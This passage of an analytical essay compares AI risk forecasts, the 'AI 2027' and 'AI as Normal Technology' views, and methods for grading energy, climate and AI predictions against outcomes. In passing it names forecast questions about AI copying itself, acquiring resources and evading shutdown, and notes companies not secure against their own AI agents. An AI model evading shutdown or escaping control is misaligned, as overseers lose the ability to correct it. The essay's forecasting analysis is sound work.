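| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
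| Most people who have studied the matter accept a theoretical way to make AI do what people intend | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about the evaluators' finding was the best one for bringing the groups together. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%.

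The sceptics thought the finding very unlikely, and without it the median concerned participant would still put the chance of catastrophe at about 23%. With it, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. A person who starts at 0.1% can't expect a much larger rise, because if she thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would later go above 1%, her present forecast would already be above 0.1%. A theoretical solution would nearly close the gap between the groups if it arrived, but both gave it a 5% chance, so by the arithmetic above it doesn't narrow the gap on average.

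Alice and Bob disagree widely, but one question resolves their disagreement because they hold very different views about the next few years. The study's real participants mostly expected the decisive events to come after 2030. In a summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that no single question is likely to resolve a large disagreement, because people who had such a question would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this doesn't necessarily follow.

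Some topics that dominate public debate were useless as cruxes. The answers to six questions would not have changed the views of either the median sceptic or the median concerned participant. These included whether growth would speed up, whether AI would become a partisan issue and whether the US government would require testing before release. The wording may partly explain this, as several participants pointed out that 4% growth would not be very surprising by historical standards.

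Among questions due to resolve by 2030, each group would have learned most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. If the median estimate among superforecasters from the earlier tournament rose to 5% or more, the median sceptic's would move to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because such a change would signal surprising news. Their explanation is sensible, but these questions give an outsider little to watch for because they don't identify the news.

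Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as that group did. A reader of the institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction, estimating that extremely bad outcomes in general were perhaps five times as likely. The organisers had also asked about one broader outcome, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The groups' median estimates were 32% and 1%, so the gap remained.

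The two groups' forecasts were closer over a much longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, a difference that a question resolving in 2030 can hardly test.

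### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. In their view, progress depends mainly on how fast organisations can adopt AI and make it reliable. They accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but expect people to outperform it in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also expect that controlling AI will give people plenty of work.

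In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Most of the points they agree on concern the period before "strong AGI". They define this as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

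| Subject | What both groups accept | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| The economy before strong AGI | Industries adopt AI gradually, and people move to tasks it can't do | How soon this period ends |
| Benchmarks | AI could beat experts on most current tests by 2027 or 2028 | How well those scores predict performance in real jobs |
| Reliability | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Whether developers fix this within about ten years or take much longer |
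| Automated AI research | Rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation brings rapid gains at all, or a lack of real-world data holds it back |
| Safety | Nobody has solved alignment, and today's AI must not control critical systems | Whether other safeguards would still work on superhuman AI |

Both groups also accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it within a decade.

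The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, at which Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. If their near-term predictions really are the same, we can't expect the events of the next few years to bring their views closer together.

They may have missed some cruxes, though, because much of the essay is about what is possible. Two people can both call an event possible when one gives it a 20% chance and the other 80%, and such an event could be an excellent crux. The authors could find out by separately writing down a probability for each statement and comparing the numbers.

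Some of the agreement was also fragile. All five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but Kokotajlo's median was 2030. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so the two groups may have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it automates the research that produces better AI. *AI 2027* does not list what would count against its forecast. It treats RE-Bench as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, so its case should weaken if AI masters such tests but research hardly speeds up.

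A reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and raised the possibility that by 2027 AI does 60–70% of AI research while people still supply the ideas. Either side could claim this as support. Narayanan and Kapoor could point to the human bottleneck, and *AI 2027* could reply that it was about to disappear. For this to be a crux, both sides would have to agree beforehand on a measure and a threshold. METR's estimate of the speed-up in benchmark scores at Anthropic is the right sort of measure, but the essay gives no figure that would count as recursive self-improvement. The authors say they are working on metrics that could tell the two futures apart early.

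### Capability, diffusion and takeoff

Sarma and colleagues sort disagreements about AGI dates into three cruxes. The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up today's methods with modest improvements, or need a fundamentally new approach. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. The takeoff crux is how fast AI would keep improving after it matched people at key cognitive tasks.

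They also say what evidence would help with each crux. For capability, it is whether models from training runs costing at least $10 billion can handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. For takeoff, it is the share of AI research that AI does, though they warn that a rising share may only keep progress at its current pace. They doubt that current data can settle the diffusion crux. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while a Danish study found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. People who expect fast diffusion respond to the Danish study that electricity also took decades to raise productivity. Their opponents respond to the ChatGPT figure that signing up for a chatbot is easier than reorganising a company. Both sides can accept both facts, so neither works as a crux.

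The sorting works well for the computer scientist and the economist, who disagree about diffusion. It also covers the subjects on which *AI 2027* differs from Narayanan and Kapoor, but those subjects are harder to separate. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the view that transformation could be slow even if the technology arrives soon. But Narayanan and Kapoor think developers would have to build strong AGI through repeated use in the real world, rather than finish it in a laboratory and then release it, so slow diffusion would also slow capability. Asking them for a capability date and then a delay, as in the conversion procedure above, therefore assumes that their view is wrong.

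Analysts also define "takeoff" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If a company greatly improved its AI in secret, takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition before it had begun by Christiano's.

Sarma and colleagues' scheme accounts for the dates of 2045 and 2450, which fit under takeoff and diffusion, but it leaves out much of what divided the 22 participants. The groups also disagreed about whether AI would tend to develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. Sarma and colleagues were explaining disagreements about dates, so the omission isn't a flaw, but anyone using their scheme to discuss risk should add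 these three questions.

The two groups had a more basic disagreement about evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. No benchmark can settle which starting point is better.

### Little sign of convergence

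Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions accounted for little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the policy response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to pay attention.

Academics who collaborate with their opponents have had somewhat more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some had run joint studies that showed when each side's intuition held. The 22 forecasters had only arguments and each other's forecasts, because no experiment can test claims about the year 2100.

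The institute also didn't ask how the cruxes would combine. Five questions that each close 5% of a gap might together close about a quarter of it, or hardly more than 5% if they all measure the same thing. Participants in a future study could estimate the probability of catastrophe given pairs of events, starting with the few that matter most to both sides.

Most of the questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute asks how much weight to give a group's forecast for 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030. Participants could answer that now. A sceptic could state how far she would raise her 0.1% if the concerned group's forecasts for 2030 proved more accurate than her own, and a concerned participant could state how far he would lower his forecast if the sceptics' proved more accurate. If both said they would hardly change their forecasts, they would at least know not to expect the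 2030 results to resolve their disagreement.

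## How energy and climate projections are checked against outcomes

The 22 forecasters have to wait until 2030 to check their forecasts, but climate and energy researchers can already compare many old projections with what happened. A simple comparison can mislead them about a model's quality, because bad inputs make even a good model's projections wrong, and a bad model is sometimes right.

### Separating wrong inputs from a wrong model

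Suppose a climate team expects forcing, the extra energy trapped by greenhouse gases and other influences, to rise by 1.5 units over thirty years. Its model predicts 0.5°C of warming per unit, so the team projects 0.75°C. Thirty years later, forcing has risen by only 1.0 unit and the world has warmed by 0.5°C. The projection was 50% too high, but when a reviewer puts the actual forcing into the model, it gives the observed 0.5°C, so the error came from the forcing scenario and not the model.

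A second team expected forcing to rise by only 0.5 units and had a model that warms by 1°C per unit.

| | Forcing | Warming per unit | Projected warming | Model's warming with the true forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 1.5 | 0.5°C | 0.75°C | 0.5°C |
| Second team | 0.5 | 1.0°C | 0.5°C | 1.0°C |
| What happened | 1.0 | 0.5°C | | |

The second team got the temperature right because its two errors cancelled out. Anyone who graded only the temperature would choose its model for the next projection, but with correct inputs that model would project twice the true warming.

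### A test of 17 climate projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues applied this method to 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperatures and CO₂ levels, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They graded only the years after publication, ending in 2017 or earlier. Modellers may have adjusted a model to fit earlier temperatures, so a good match with those years is weaker evidence that the model predicts well.

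They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. By that criterion, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent, four had too much warming and three had too little. They then repeated the test on the warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Doubling the CO₂ in the air produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, so the result is the warming that a doubling would cause. This time 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, as five had moved into agreement and one had moved out.

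The most famous of these climate projections is James Hansen's from 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. In his Scenario B, which he thought was perhaps the most plausible of three, the world warmed about 54% more than it did. But forcing in the scenario also rose 27% faster than the average estimate of what happened, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The scenario therefore had roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the range of uncertainty.

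Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than assuming no warming.

| Projection | Score on temperature alone | Score after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
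| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Like the invented second team, Mitchell made two errors that nearly cancelled out. His model warmed too much per unit of forcing, but he left out every greenhouse gas except CO₂. Hansen's Scenario C came from the same model as A and B, so its low score reflects the test more than the model. The scenario assumed drastic emission cuts that kept forcing roughly constant after 2000. Temperatures lag behind forcing, so the modelled world kept warming for a while, and dividing that warming by a small change in forcing exaggerates the response. The correction works only when the assumed inputs were reasonably close to the real ones.

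The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so allowing for forcing raised some projections' scores and lowered others. A projection can also pass because its uncertainty is wide. The IPCC's 2001 projection passed, although its corrected score could lie anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98. Even so, 14 passes out of 17 is good evidence that these models captured how temperature responds to forcing. Their inputs were less accurate, and most of the projections overestimated atmospheric CO₂.

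### The American reference case

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) compares its own reference case projections with actual outcomes, and by 2008 its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* covered editions going back to 1982. For each past year, the agency takes every edition that projected that year and averages the percentage errors, ignoring whether each projection was too high or too low. If the true figure was 10 and three editions projected 11, 12 and 13, the average error is 20%. The figures below come from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022). Those for nuclear, coal, wind and solar power use editions from 2007 onwards, and the others use editions from 1994 onwards.

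| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 98% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |

Projections of total energy consumption are much more accurate than projections for individual energy sources. Total consumption changes slowly because people keep cars, boilers and factory machines for many years. Electricity generation from all sources also has to add up to demand, so an overestimate for coal tends to go with an underestimate for gas, wind or solar. A 9% error is still less impressive than it sounds, because copying the latest figure forward would probably have been more accurate since the mid-2000s. EIA's *Annual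 Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) shows that American energy use has been roughly flat over that period, while successive editions of the Outlook projected growth.

Percentage errors can also be misleading about size. Coal and solar had similar percentage errors, but the average error was 513 billion kilowatt-hours for coal and 38 billion for solar. For net petroleum imports, the average error was 487.5%. The United States became a net exporter in late 2019, so actual net imports passed through zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large percentage.

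The agency's averages mix input errors with model errors. The agency sets the oil price and economic growth before running the model, and it names them as two of the main causes of error. Its growth assumptions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year, which after ten years would make the economy about 8% larger or smaller than assumed. A reviewer can estimate the effect of these input errors by rerunning the old model with the actual oil price and growth. *Why did the historical energy forecasting succeed or fail?* (Liao, Cai and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2010 study by Lady that compared results from actual and assumed inputs in this way.

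### The International Energy Agency's record

Liao and colleagues could not rerun the IEA's model, which they call a "black box", so they used regression to see which input errors went along with errors in the agency's demand projections. Errors in economic growth mattered most, followed by errors in fuel prices. The projections were worst for China, where the 2004 outlook's projection of growth in energy use up to 2010 was off by about 5.7 percentage points a year. Regression is weaker evidence than rerunning the model, because it shows only that two errors tended to occur together.

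In a broader check published in 2025, Lopez and colleagues compared the outlooks of 1993 to 2022 with what happened. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report in a column for pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for solar power were far too low. Pielke used the same data in *Hits and Misses* (2025), published in The Honest Broker. He found that the editions of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in electricity from coal, and that the agency had cut this projection substantially by 2010 and cut it again in the editions of 2020 to 2022.

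The agency's 2022 outlook included a scenario, designed to be ambitious, in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050. In that scenario, the solar capacity installed each year peaks at 657 gigawatts in 2040. Actual installations had nearly reached that level by 2024, when the world installed 593 gigawatts.

### Why solar was underestimated for so long

For years the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that annual renewable installations would barely grow. pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015) reported that the world had added 130 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2014, while the agency's New Policies Scenario projected additions of only 144 gigawatts a year through 2040. In 2024, the world added four times that much in solar capacity alone. When annual installations grow by 25% a year, they double about every three years, so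 a flat projection soon falls far behind.

Some of the error in the American projections comes from EIA's assumption that tax credits end on the date in the law, since Congress has extended the credits for wind and solar several times. This explanation works less well for the IEA. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that policies in the IEA's New Policies Scenario continued past their expiry dates, yet projected installations still stayed nearly flat.

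Out-of-date data also contributed to the errors. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) examines 741 solar and 516 wind scenarios from the IPCC's last assessment and finds that correcting the starting value removes much of their bias. Suppose a modeller starts with a panel price of $1,000 and projects a fall of 5% a year, which gives $774 after five years. If the price actually started at $700 and fell by 10% a year, it would be $413 by then. With the right starting price, the modeller would have projected $542, so nearly two-thirds of the error came from the out-of-date starting price.

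Lopez, Keiner and Breyer also blame the design of the agency's model. They believe it includes only large batteries, not those in homes and cars, which could store cheap solar power for the evening. They may be right, but they have a rival model to defend. Their group's research puts the world's future solar capacity at 63.4 terawatts, compared with 15.5 by 2050 in the agency's most ambitious scenario. It is too early to check either figure against outcomes.

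Simply extending past growth would have overestimated solar energy's share of supply. Solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculates that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. Its share is still far below that. Reviewers can compare a complicated model with a simple extrapolation like this one to see whether the added complexity was worthwhile.

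### Can a scenario that is "not a forecast" be graded?

IEA's *Understanding GEC Model scenarios* states that its scenarios "are not predictions" and do not contain a single view of the future. In pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra reports that the agency defends its solar projections by saying that the scenario assumes no new policies and that it is not to blame if people use it as a forecast. Hoekstra replies that the projections are still very wrong after allowing for policy. New policies could explain the whole gap only if governments had added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do.

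The agency has a point, since a scenario isn't wrong just because governments did something it left out. But many scenarios contain a conditional forecast. In 1998 the IEA called one of its scenarios an illustration of how energy demand and prices "are likely to develop" if trends and policies continued. If they do continue, that statement can be proved wrong. EIA wrote in 2022 that its projections show "what we believe would happen given specific assumptions". In 2026 it changed "would" to "could", which makes the projections much harder to test because a claim about what could happen is consistent with almost any outcome.

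To grade a conditional forecast, a reviewer needs its assumptions as numbers. The assumed conditions must also have roughly held, or the reviewer must be able to correct for the difference. A second published case makes that correction easier. Suppose an agency projects 20 gigawatts of new solar power if a subsidy expires and 35 if parliament renews it. Parliament renews it, and companies build 60. The renewal explains 15 gigawatts of the 40-gigawatt error in the expiry case, and the other 25 come from the model or its other inputs. Without the second case, the agency could attribute all 40 to the renewal. EIA has sometimes published cases for proposed policies, which reviewers can use to make this correction.

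Some corrections are impossible because the cause of the error can't be established. In *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, Hausfather asks whether the old high-emissions scenarios now look so unlikely because climate policy and cheap clean energy changed the world's course, or because the scenarios were implausible from the start. He thinks the answer is largely unknowable, because it depends on what would have happened without those changes. In 2008, Pielke and two co-authors criticised baseline scenarios for assuming too much spontaneous progress in cutting carbon. Their criticism is a reason not to conclude from hindsight alone that the high-emissions scenarios were always implausible.

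Some energy scenarios, like *AI 2040*, describe a goal, and they aren't wrong just because governments don't follow them. In the IEA's sustainability scenarios, energy demand levels off from about 2020 and nuclear power grows quickly, and neither has happened. Reviewers can still check whether the agency left out an easier route to the same target. Solar installations have far exceeded even the agency's ambitious path, which suggests that it did.

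Reviewers can also grade a whole set of scenarios at once. IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* lists what its scenarios allow the agency to "assert with confidence", including that demand for energy services such as heating and transport will rise. The agency expects this in every scenario, so if demand didn't rise, it couldn't blame the choice of scenario. Outcomes can also fall outside the range that a set of scenarios covers. American gas production in some years exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case, which EIA designed to show unusually rapid growth.

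### Habits that make checks possible

Reviewers first need the old editions of the projections. De Vos and de Jager (2014) remark in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* that scenario builders seldom like looking back, but that others can do so when scenarios are published every year. Lopez and colleagues have released their data as a spreadsheet, and with its latest review, EIA published a file of projections from most of its cases since 2005. Reviewing is much harder when a publisher replaces an old projection on its website without keeping a copy.

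Variables must also keep the same definitions over time. Liao and colleagues found that the IEA had changed its regional groups as countries such as Mexico and Poland joined the OECD, so "OECD demand" in two editions could cover different countries. They had to compare growth rates instead of amounts. The EIA lacked detailed data on small solar installations before 2014, which added to the apparent error in its solar projections. A publisher that has to change a definition can report both versions for a few years.

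A fixed schedule makes it harder to review only the good years. EIA described its reviews as annual in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2015), but by 2018 it had tied them to the full outlooks it publishes every other year. EIA released the newest review in March 2026 with no date set for the next. That review focuses on trends instead of the table of average errors, which will make it harder to see whether accuracy is improving. The schedule also has to leave enough time between a projection and its review. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main count because ten years of temperatures were too few to tell a good projection from a bad one.

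The reviewer should preferably be someone other than the author, because the author has a reason to blame the inputs for any errors. EIA deserves credit for publishing its own errors, but it also decides which ones to explain. Outsiders have interests too; Lopez and colleagues, for example, have a rival model. Even the climate test was not fully independent, since Gavin Schmidt, one of its four authors, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projections. But the team published its code and data, so a critic who suspects favouritism can rerun the comparison with different forcing estimates.

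## Grading AI scenarios against events and against each other

An energy projection comes with a unit and a year, so a reviewer can look up the outcome. Many claims about AI have neither, so someone has to restate them before anyone can tell whether they came true.

### Making a claim gradable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction testable. It interpreted powerful AI as AI that can do three kinds of work with virtually no human help: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July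 2027, the prediction is false. AI research should be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. The other two could take longer to judge, especially if a company doesn't release its best model.

The claim also needed a probability. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but Anthropic had elsewhere used words such as "could". Redwood's author assumed the company meant about 50% and himself estimated 6%.

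He did not want to wait until mid-2027 to find out whether Anthropic was right, so he worked backwards to what should happen before then if it was. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day of an engineer's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
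| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |

Even these markers can be disputed. Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave an average coding uplift of 4, above the marker for June, while Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2, well below it. The author should have said whose measurement would count. He did better with task length, where he suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to allow for the difference between test tasks and real ones. Halving METR's estimate of 12 hours for February 2026 gives 6 hours, a little short of the March marker. The original 12-hour estimate was also well ahead of the trend he had cited as his main reason for doubt, which reached 16 hours only at the end of 2026.

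Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Redwood Research thought this had not come true, though it called the situation complicated, and it also objected to the measure. Anthropic's employees reported working only 20–40% faster at a time when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed. A prediction about lines of code can therefore come true even if productivity rises only modestly.

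### The February 2026 grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many numbers, so its authors had less to restate. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions with the pace multiplier:

pace = actual progress ÷ progress predicted for the same period

A simple example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real bugs in open-source software. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% when the scenario was published to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so progress was about 0.2 times as fast as predicted.

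| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | A curve from the timelines model | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Uplift in AI software research | A rising multiplier | Far behind |
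| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The team graded the time horizon twice because it had two curves. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph it originally shared, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the April 2025 model, chosen from runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The scenario itself did not state these horizons clearly. In a comment under AI Futures Project's grading, a reader who had seen several versions of the graph asked for each fictional model's release date and time horizon.

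This problem will be worse in the next grading. Run at the speed of *AI 2027*, the old model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, while the new model gives about a year. If the real horizon were three months, progress would be far ahead of the old model's forecast but far behind the new model's.

The authors put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaging within each category and then across categories. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, so it dominates any average that weights each prediction equally.

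An invented example shows the effect. Suppose all seven computing predictions have a pace of 1, and four other categories contain two predictions each, all with a pace of 0.5:

average over predictions = (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.73

average over categories = (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.60

The authors preferred the average over categories because they are mostly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly. This is reasonable because computing power is closer to what climate researchers would call an input, and a forecaster with a poor model can still get an input right. The choice also lowered the authors' own score, so they are very unlikely to have made it to look better. A different average would suit readers who mainly want to know whether the data centres are on schedule.

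### From a pace to a date

If events keep moving at the same fraction of the predicted pace, each arrives after:

actual delay = predicted delay ÷ pace

In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts all of 2027, from month 21 to month 33 after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from month 32 to month 51, or December 2027 to July 2029.

| Pace | 21 months becomes | 33 months becomes |
|---|---|---|
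| 65% | 32 (December 2027) | 51 (July 2029) |
| 75% | 28 (August 2027) | 44 (December 2028) |
| 90% | 23 (March 2027) | 37 (May 2028) |

The choice between the two averages therefore moves the projected end of takeoff by seven months. The team also expected growth in training computation and in the number of researchers to slow. After adjusting for this with the AI Futures Model, the team arrived at dates of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

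By summer 2026 the estimated pace had risen to about 75%. In August, AI Futures Project gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on which predictions it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and said 60% would put it in early 2028. He gave this method little weight compared with the model, and it led him to move his date forward by only one month.

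Some of the rise reflects actual events. In February, the leading company's valuation had been growing at 44% of the predicted pace, but a few months later Lifland judged it to be about on trend. Revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction. The team also changed the test. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had done well. It left out the prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and it began to grade public and internal uplift separately. These changes may roughly cancel out, but a reader can't tell how much of the increase from 65% came from faster progress. The team could have settled this by also publishing the August result under February's rules.

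### How much one uplift estimate matters

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, thought the 65% figure was too generous. He argued that the most important part of *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that by the authors' own estimate this speedup was at only 17% of what they had predicted. He thought the aggregate figure mostly reflected measures less directly related to what AI can do in the world, such as benchmark scores and data centres.

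Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that 17% was misleading because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose a team believes that AI makes research 25% faster in April and predicts 50% by December. It later decides that the April figure was really 5%, and it measures 30% in December. The speedup has grown by 5 of the predicted 25 percentage points if measured from the original April estimate, a pace of 20%, but by all 25 if measured from the corrected one.

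The difference matters a great deal when someone converts the pace into a date. If uplift is growing as predicted but is six months behind, a milestone 21 months away arrives after 27 months. At a pace of 20%, it would take 105. The pace multiplier treats every shortfall as slow growth, so it gives the wrong date when the real mistake was about where things stood at the start. (Lifland's comment also calls the result "17% slower", which would mean a pace of 83%, but both authors describe the number as very low.)

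Newman accepted the explanation and added two corrections to his post. He was still right that uplift is central to the scenario and that its authors had overestimated it. Uplift is also the quantity they can measure least well. Sarma and colleagues report that in METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median estimate of a twofold coding uplift. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software research as a whole 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. Its authors think the staff's figure implies a much smaller research speed-up than that, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run.

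Revenue is easier to observe, but people interpret it differently. Kokotajlo considers it fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. Newman agreed that combined annualised revenue of about $60 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic was extraordinary for such a young technology, but he thought it was low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied. Both can be right, because Kokotajlo was checking revenue against a prediction, while Newman was considering how much AI that capable could earn.

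### Who decides whether a prediction came true

AI Futures Project graded its qualitative predictions more gently than its numerical ones. *AI 2027* described coding agents taking instructions through the workplace messaging programs Slack or Teams. AI Futures Project found that such use was not especially common, but considered the prediction right in spirit because people were giving agents more autonomy. That reading is fair, though a stricter grader would mark the prediction half wrong.

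They graded some other predictions more strictly. They had predicted that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but conceded that the lead among American companies was more like 0 to 2 months. A commenter replied that no company was in the lead any more, since each was ahead in different areas, and that the authors had not said which company they meant. The same commenter had taken another prediction, that companies would update their models "frequently", to mean retraining every day or week, and would have given it a B or B minus.

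Some of AI 2027's correct predictions were very easy to make. The scenario says that OpenBrain has a written document setting out how its model should behave, but its authors acknowledged that real companies already had such documents when it was published. Climate researchers avoid giving credit for such predictions by scoring a projection against the assumption that nothing changes. A grader of AI scenarios could leave out whatever was already true at publication.

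In August the team judged that the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next chapter was less accurate. As far as the team could tell, China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. American companies were also not secure against their own AI agents, so the level of security the scenario gave OpenBrain looked too high. But the scenario was nearly right about the gap between Chinese and American models, which it put at about six months and which measured about seven.

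The team's largest error was about public attention. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no progress, but the team felt that AI had become much more prominent in a year and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. The choice may have been wrong, but if graders replace a measure whenever it conflicts with their impressions, the prediction can no longer fail. The original result should therefore stay in the record beside any new measure.

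Even a prediction in dollars can be hard to grade. The February post said that *AI 2027* predicted a 2026 valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, but Lifland later checked and found that the prediction was $3 trillion for December. *AI 2027* also predicted $1 trillion for April 2026. In the comments on Newman's post, a reader who trusted only official valuations put OpenAI at $852 billion, while others cited a value slightly over $1 trillion from secondary markets, where investors trade existing shares. OpenAI's valuation was therefore either about 15% below the April prediction or in line with it, depending on the source.

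Outside graders face the same choices. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) assesses Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, which also expected AGI around 2027. The scorecard counts his view of open-source AI as a clear miss, though it concedes that he would be right on a narrow reading, since the best models are still proprietary. It uses a broader reading because the essay's policy advice, such as treating model weights as state secrets, depends on that reading. Grading the reading that the advice depends on is a good rule for ambiguous claims, provided the grader publishes both readings. The scorecard also puts AI revenue behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year, so the same revenue growth counts against him and in favour of *AI 2027*.

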